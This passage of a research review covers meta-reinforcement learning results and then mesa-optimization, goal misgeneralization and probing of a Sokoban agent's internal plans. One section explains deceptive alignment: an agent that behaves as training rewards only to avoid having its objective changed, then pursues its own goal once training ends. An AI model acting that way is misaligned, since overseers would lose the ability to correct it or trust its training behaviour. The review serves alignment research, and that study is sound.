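Kirsch and Raventós gave their transformers the correct answers as input. An agent has to find out through trial and error what earns reward, and Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to do this by imitation. They ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many tasks and recorded everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its final skill. The transformer then learned to predict each recorded action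 $a_t$ from the preceding history $h_{t-1}$ and the current observation $o_t$, by minimising

$$-\sum_t\log P_\theta(a_t\,|\,h_{t-1},o_t).$$

The recorded agent keeps getting better, so predicting it well requires predicting its next improvement. Improvement only shows over several episodes, and the transformer needed two to four episodes of history in its input to become a nearly optimal learner. After training, its weights stayed fixed, and it acted on new tasks using its own experience as the history.

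One test used bandits with ten arms. In 95% of the training bandits, the rewards were mostly on odd-numbered arms, while in the test they were mostly on even-numbered ones. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had imitated, while RL² learned the training bandits but failed on the reversed ones. RL² probably failed because meta-training had rewarded it for favouring odd arms. Wang and colleagues' agents came to rely on linked arms in a similar way. UCB has no initial preference for any arm, so the transformer was less likely to acquire one by imitating it.

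In another test, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a grid of 81 squares. This gives 6,561 combinations of positions, and fewer than 2,000 occurred in training. The transformer performed almost optimally on combinations that were mostly new. It also learned to find a hidden platform in a three-dimensional water maze from images alone, and came within 13% of RL². The records of learning were essential, because a transformer trained only on recordings of experts mostly failed to improve with experience.

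The transformer could even learn faster than the algorithm it imitated. Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of each recording, which made improvement look faster in the training data, and the transformer reproduced that pace. But each test kept its environment's rules and changed only where the rewards were. Even the reversed bandits, which were far from the training distribution, still had ten arms.

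### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent faced a much wider range of tasks. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained it like RL², but with a large transformer as its memory. It acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world where each task has its own goal, terrain, objects and rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. Some or all of the rules can be hidden from the agent, so it has to experiment. XLand allows over $10^{40}$ tasks, and the main single-player agent trained on a pool of 25 billion, with a curriculum that favoured tasks at the edge of its abilities. It attempted each task one to six times in a row, and each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds.

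The researchers held out 1,000 tasks generated in the same way as the training tasks, along with 30 single-player and 28 two-player tasks written by hand, and checked that none was in the training set. The single-player agent scored higher with more attempts on over 80% of the generated tasks. On the 30 hand-written single-player tasks, its median score rose about as steeply as that of human players, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. In one of these tasks, combining the wrong objects led to a dead end. The agent tried different combinations at first, then repeated the successful one more and more efficiently. With eight attempts, its performance came close to that of a version fine-tuned on the test tasks.

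The agent can't have stored a separate answer for every possible task, and working out a hidden rule requires more than finding a new location or slope. But the hand-written tasks use the same objects and the same small language of rules as the training tasks, so the agent may have learned a good way to search the rules this language allows. Its failures fit this explanation. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but the agent could not, and such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Human demonstrations helped on some tasks but did not overcome the limits set by the training tasks.

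How long agents kept improving also depended on the number of attempts in training. Agents trained on up to six attempts stopped improving after about 13, much as learned optimizers can stall on runs longer than those they were meta-trained on. An agent trained on up to 24 attempts, with a longer memory, kept improving for over half an hour.

As in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, task diversity and memory both helped. Scores rose when the pool grew from 200 million to 25 billion tasks, especially for the larger of two networks. An agent with an ordinary recurrent network hardly adapted, but adding attention over its past activations recovered most of the transformer's advantage.

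### Language models that try again

Language models can already learn from examples in a prompt, but reinforcement learning on single attempts often gives them a fixed way of acting. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, introduced LaMer, which trains a language model on up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what happened, and both the reflection and the record of the attempt stay in its input. An action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ receives credit

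$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m>n}\gamma^{\,m-n}g_0^{(m)},$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the discounted reward of a whole later attempt, and $\gamma$ is 0.6. If the first attempt earns nothing and the second earns 1, the actions in the first receive a credit of 0.6. Under ordinary reinforcement learning they would receive none. An attempt that fails but reveals useful information can therefore be worth making.

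The researchers applied this to Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. Its success rate was higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each update. After ordinary training, the model benefited little from retries. For example, when trained with one standard method, it solved 48.8% of Minesweeper boards on the first attempt and only 51.6% within three.

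These gains are on the training environments, but Jiang and colleagues also report that LaMer does better than ordinary reinforcement learning on harder and previously unseen tasks. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to games with several players and reports strong generalization to unseen opponents, although the rules of the game can stay the same when the opponent is new.

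The outer loop can also improve a model's instructions instead of its weights. *Meta-TTL* (2026) searches for a prompt that tells a language model how to learn from one attempt to the next, in sessions that include six episodes of a text adventure. The search costs about $30 to $70 per benchmark in model usage. The resulting prompts describe how to learn from earlier attempts instead of how to solve a particular game, and include advice such as keeping only verified knowledge. Since these meta-parameters are ordinary text, anyone can check whether they contain solutions to the training tasks, which is hard with a network's weights.

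*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that researchers have tested most language agents trained by reinforcement learning on tasks similar to those in training, so how well they transfer to different tasks is still an open question. Testing an agent on a game left out of meta-training would be stricter, but it still couldn't fully separate learning from recognition, because a language model has probably read the rules of well-known games and advice on how to play them. Newly invented games would be a cleaner test.

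### New instances and new families

Robot benchmarks avoid the problem of prior reading, and some of them separate new instances of a task from new families. The ML10 and ML45 versions of Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, use different task families for training and testing. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, combined an RL²-style agent with test-time-training layers, which update their memory by gradient descent. They report a success rate above 50% on the held-out families, where the advantage over earlier methods was more notable than on new instances of familiar families. Gradient descent works on many kinds of problem, so a memory that uses it may depend less on the training families than one whose update rule is entirely learned.

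An agent may still succeed on a new family of tasks without learning it. In ML10 and ML45, the agent can observe the position of its goal, and some movements it learned in training may work in the new families without adaptation. Improvement from one episode to the next would be better evidence of learning than the final success rate.

The size of the change matters too. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents that had learned from recorded data. Their scores stayed fairly close to those on familiar tasks when the test tasks lay between those seen in training, such as intermediate running speeds, but fell further when the tasks lay outside the training range, such as new directions for a four-legged robot. Both tests changed only the numbers in a familiar rule, so a change in parameters alone can lower scores.

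*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how agents adapt when the objective changes. It compared standard meta-reinforcement learning, which trains on a set of given objectives, with a method that first learns a broad range of behaviours without being given objectives, then uses the observed rewards to infer which behaviour fits. The standard method overfitted when it had few training objectives, but did well on similar tasks when it had more. On three new objectives for a simulated walking robot, the standard agent failed to follow the reward signal, while the other method kept improving well beyond the length of its training episodes. The standard agent had learned how to respond to rewards only for objectives similar to those in its training.

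## Whether an inner learner has an objective of its own

The simulated walking agent that failed to follow a new reward signal may have lacked the skill to do so. It may also have been pursuing something other than reward, but that explanation makes sense only if the agent pursues anything at all. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms that later work uses for this problem.

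### What counts as an optimizer

"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. The training algorithm that produces a network is the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses, such as expected reward, is the base objective. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose among options is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever training happened to find. The inner alignment problem is making the two objectives agree. Outer alignment is the separate problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want.

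In meta-learning, the outer loop is the base optimizer and the inner learner is a possible mesa-optimizer. Whether it qualifies depends on whether it carries out a search internally. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. The person who designed the cap did that search earlier.

A thermostat-like policy that turns the heating on below 20 °C and off above it isn't an optimizer either. It holds the room at 20 °C, but it only compares two numbers and doesn't search through alternatives.

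A Bayes-optimal bandit player may or may not be an optimizer. It could be a lookup table, like the coin-flip predictor described earlier, with one entry for each combination of counts. It would then play optimally without searching. A program that worked through every possible future before each pull would play equally well, and it would be an optimizer. Mikulik and colleagues' results do not show which of the two their networks resemble.

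A learned optimizer searches through weights for a low loss, as gradient descent does, so it fits the definition at least loosely. But it is given the loss with each new problem, and its developers trained it to optimize. Hubinger and colleagues therefore call this meta-optimization and reserve "mesa-optimization" for networks that end up optimizing because it helps with some other task. When learned optimizers failed in the experiments on larger networks, they mostly diverged or stalled, which looks like poor optimization rather than pursuit of another goal.

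The clearest case is a network that plans. TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent, computes its action values partly by searching a tree of predicted states. Its designers built in this search, which makes it an optimizer by design. If training alone had produced the same search in an ordinary network, that network would be a mesa-optimizer.

### Does learning within a task require search?

Matthew Botvinick, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the recurrent agents, described in an interview how one learning algorithm had produced another that nobody designed. In 2020 his remarks set off a dispute among AI safety researchers over whether this was already mesa-optimization. The argument that it was is that training on tasks with hidden properties selects policies that learn, and learning is a form of optimization. Such training would therefore produce optimizers that nobody designed, and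 their objectives may differ from the intended one.

The claim that training on hidden tasks selects for policies that learn is close to a theorem. A policy that ignores its history can't beat chance on Wang and colleagues' bandits, so the best policy has to depend on history. Critics replied that this is unsurprising and follows from ordinary reinforcement learning theory, because a bandit agent uses its past payouts to choose an action just as a Pong agent uses the ball's position to choose a move. They were right about the best policy, but the outer loop still has to find it, and most of Wang and colleagues' networks never mastered Harlow's task.

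It is much more doubtful that learning is optimization. A player that adds up wins and pulls the arm with the higher total is learning, but it doesn't generate plans and compare them. Learning does count as optimization if an "optimizer" is anything that uses feedback to get better results. But that definition covers every agent that adapts quickly, so you could no longer infer from the label how an agent works or what it would do elsewhere.

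Defenders of the argument pointed to behaviour that looks like planning, such as the agent's choices in the two-step task and the RL² agent's shorter second path through a maze, but such behaviour can't show what the hidden state computes. Wang and colleagues themselves didn't take the two-step choices as proof of planning. The RL² agent searches for its target by moving through the maze, and a few habits plus a memory of the successful turns might be enough for that.

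If dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in the way Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick propose, and if the prefrontal cortex plans, then reinforcement learning has produced an inner planner at least once. That would be some reason to expect planning in larger recurrent agents, but the evidence for their theory is mostly indirect so far.

The dispute produced a useful distinction between mesa-search and mesa-control. In mesa-search, the trained system generates options and picks the one that scores best. In mesa-control, it steers towards a result by reacting to feedback, like the thermostat. Search seems more worrying because it can turn up actions that never occurred in training, whereas a thermostat can't find a new way to cool the room, such as opening a window.

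In practice, the line between systems that search and systems that only react is blurred. The Rescorla–Wagner rule is thermostat-like, since it only nudges an estimate towards each new reward, yet an agent built from such updates can adapt to situations it has never met. A controller trained to copy the choices of a system that searches would also make the same choices, including the harmful ones, without searching, so finding no search inside a network is little reassurance.

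### Why varied tasks might favour search

Even if existing bandit agents don't search, there is an argument that varied tasks push training in that direction. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* presents it as a toy model. Suppose training has to prepare a network for $N$ situations, each of which needs its own policy. The model measures effort in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidate policies. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend some of them, $f(x)$, on building a network that contributes $x$ bits of its own in whatever situation it faces, and it divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then receives

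$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $P=1000$ and $f(x)=x/10$. With 5 situations, training without inner search gives each one 200 bits, while putting everything into inner search gives each one only 100. With 100 situations, each one gets 10 bits without inner search and still gets 100 with it.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications. The important one for meta-learning is the assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy. Bandits differ in their payouts, but one counting rule works for all of them, so an outer loop can handle any number of bandits without producing an inner learner that searches. The argument should apply better to tasks like the Adaptive Agent's, where the right sequence of actions depends on which rules hold.

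Hubinger and colleagues also expect memory to favour search, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation. An experiment in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) fits this view. Among Sokoban agents that used roughly equal computation per step, the best recurrent agent had four layers and outscored the best non-recurrent agent, which had eight. The recurrent agent could apparently continue a computation from one move to the next.

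### When the reward input and the goal come apart

If a meta-trained RL² agent has an objective, there is an unusual ambiguity about what it is. After meta-training, reward affects the agent only as a number among its inputs, and during meta-training that number always matched the reward that the outer loop was maximising.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this kind of ambiguity with a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. If training rewards only the light, an agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises light behave identically, so training doesn't select between them. An RL² agent could likewise be aiming for a high number at its reward input or for the event that normally produces that number. It could also be following a fixed rule without any aim.

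In a plain bandit, inverting the reward input can't show whether an agent has an objective, or which one, because that input is its only evidence about which arm is good. Suppose the arms win with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent sees a 0 whenever it wins and a 1 whenever it loses. An agent that favours the arm with more recorded wins will settle on the worse arm and win about 10 of 100 pulls instead of about 90. An agent that seeks a high reward input would do this, but so would one that cared about real wins and trusted its input. The lookup table would also make this mistake, though it has no objective.

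Wang and colleagues' 11-armed bandit shows that the reward input can be far from a measure of success. The agent used the informative arm's small payout only as a clue to the target. Each possible reward had its own input, so the agent received the payout as a label rather than a quantity. If someone swapped the labels for 0.2 and 0.3, the agent would presumably respond to a payout of 0.2 by going to arm 3 instead of arm 2.

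A better test needs a goal that the agent can recognise without the reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. That agent could be given a reward input and a memory, trained on many such mazes, and then placed in one where reaching the red door leaves the input at 0 and stepping on a plain blue tile sets it to 1. Once the agent had found both, its next attempts would be evidence of whether it was pursuing the red door or the reward.

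| Behaviour on later attempts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Goes back to the blue tile | Reward-seeking, or use of the reward as a clue to the target's location |
| Goes back to the red door | A proxy goal or habit built into the weights |
| Wanders, or starts its search again | Neither; the unfamiliar combination has broken the learned procedure |

Going back to the door isn't necessarily a fault. If the developers wanted an agent that reaches doors, one that keeps going to the door is safer than one that always follows the number.

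An agent that returns to the tile may value the number itself or only use it as a clue to the target's location. An experimenter could test this by adding a switch that holds the input at 1 and visibly changes nothing else. The switch would be useless to an agent that only needs to locate the target. An agent that stays at the switch may be seeking reward, but it may also be following the simple rule "repeat whatever came before a high input." Only examining the inside of the network could distinguish these explanations.

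None of the experiments on meta-trained agents described so far makes this comparison. The closest is the simulation in which Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues altered the prediction-error input to their network. This changed the network's choices, but it doesn't show whether the network valued the signal or only trusted it as information.

The RL² agent that failed on Laskin and colleagues' reversed bandits may have learned a preference for odd-numbered arms, or only a strong expectation that they give reward. Many more pulls might show which, since evidence can overturn an expectation but wouldn't remove a preference.

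An objective could also depend on inputs in a more worrying way. A network might learn what the base objective is and pursue it only to avoid being modified, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent's objective is to reach corner B, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. If the agent goes to B in the first of two training episodes, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both, it keeps its objective and reaches B in all three episodes after training.

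This strategy makes sense only if the agent's objective extends across weight updates. The agent also has to know that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and expect that selection to end. RL² resets its hidden state for each new task, and its inputs don't describe the outer loop. Receiving reward as an input doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to behave this way.

### Competence at the wrong goal

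Experiments with ordinary reinforcement learning agents show that a trained agent can at least behave as though it had the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent acts skilfully in a new environment but advances a goal its developers did not intend, and distinguishes it from capability misgeneralization, in which the agent acts clumsily. A remedy for one can make the other worse. For example, if an agent plans with a faulty measure of success, better predictions will make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

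*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated goal misgeneralization in agents trained on Procgen, whose randomly generated levels are meant to teach skills that generalise. The agents still failed when the researchers slightly modified the environments. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) summarises the definition as earning a high reward in training, then a low reward in a new environment while still acting capably. This can happen when training isn't varied enough, or when a proxy matches the intended goal in training but not in later environments. More varied training reduced the problem in some of the experiments.

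The definition concerns what the agent *appears* to optimise, so such failures show a mismatch in behaviour but don't show that the agent contains a mesa-objective. An agent that had learned to go where rewards usually were would fail in the same way without representing any goal.

Averaging over training levels may contribute to the problem. Training usually aims for a high average reward over randomly generated levels, and a meta-loss is also an average over tasks. Suppose that 99 mazes in 100 have a red door and the last has a blue door and a red object. An agent that goes to anything red scores 0.99 on average, so training that stops within 1% of the best possible score can leave it unchanged. An alternative is to minimize the maximum regret, which judges the agent by the level on which it falls furthest short of the best policy. Here that level is the maze with the blue door, where the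 agent scores 0.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can result from training that approximately maximises expected value, but not from training that approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In the paper's grid-world experiments, standard training on random levels led to goal misgeneralization. Methods that use regret to choose the training levels were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy the theory requires.

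In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested choosing environments adversarially, so that training includes cases where the intended objective and simpler alternatives would lead to different behavior. They warned that the number of alternatives to rule out grows exponentially with the complexity of the intended objective. Regret-based training also can't use a level that its generator never produces. If every maze the generator can produce has a red door and no other red objects, no choice of mazes will distinguish an agent that seeks the door from one that seeks red objects.

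### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

To find out whether an agent has an objective as well as a habit, researchers have to examine its computation. They have made the most progress with agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. They have mostly studied the DRC, a recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The usual version has three LSTM layers that store activations for every square of the board, and it runs all three layers three times before each move. The network has no built-in planner, and its training is model-free, with a reward of 1 for each box placed on a target, a reward of 10 for finishing the level, and a penalty of 0.1 per step.

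In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to predict from these activations which way a box would move from each square. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. To test whether the agent used this information, the team edited the activations until the probe gave a different direction. The agent's behaviour changed to match in 49% of cases. When the team tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. Edits based on a similar probe for the agent's own movements worked much less often, in 7% and 21% of cases on the same two measures.

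Giving the agent six extra rounds of computation before its first move also raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without them, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. At the start of these circles, the probe's score for predicting the agent's plan was 51%, compared with 68% at the same stage of other episodes, and it then improved faster than usual. The six extra rounds eliminated about 75% of the early circles. Most of this walking therefore seems to be a way of gaining time to compute before an irreversible push.

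A plan that improves with time does not prove that the agent is searching. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best, and they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not do this. They couldn't find a stored value for each plan, and the agent's need for thinking time showed no relation to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is more favorable to the idea of a search, one that runs from the boxes and the targets at once, but it bases that interpretation on observations of how the plans developed.

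Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced much of the mechanism in the weights. Of the network's 96 hidden channels, 59 store parts of a plan. A high activation at a square in one of these means, for example, "a box here will move right". When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

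The network builds a plan in roughly four stages:

1. Some weights activate squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Others extend these beginnings one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that an alternative can develop.
4. When two paths leave a box in different directions, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

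The researchers confirmed the last stage by cutting the connections between two directions, which left both paths active. They also used their account to change what the agent could do. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level. The main components also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

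Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that the network they studied is one. The network develops alternatives and discards the worse ones, which is much closer to search than anything found in a bandit agent. Its objective is less clear. Activations in the plan channels behave somewhat like values, since targets make them positive and obstacles make them negative. But they don't decrease with the length of a path, even though every step in training carries a penalty of 0.1. The agent usually takes shorter paths because these are the first to connect a box with a target. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths.

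If the activations are the objective, then the network's objective differs from the training reward, though harmlessly. It seems equally fair to say that the preference for short paths comes from the timing of the search and isn't part of any score, in which case the network meets only part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition. This might also explain why the 2024 study did not find a value for each plan, because the competition is between moves at particular squares, not between complete plans. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists features of emergent planning in such agents, including refining plans gradually, revising inferior routes, extending plans from both ends and forming several partial plans at once. These features describe how a plan forms, and an agent could have all of them without storing a separate objective.

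Sokoban also differs from the tasks that produce inner learners, because the agent sees the whole board and never has to discover what earns reward. The DRC is therefore good evidence that model-free training can produce something like search in a recurrent network, but not that RL² agents search or have goals. Researchers could apply the same methods to an agent with a reward input. If they found where it stores its estimate of how good each option is, they could run it in the maze with the red door and the blue tile and see which of the two raises that estimate.
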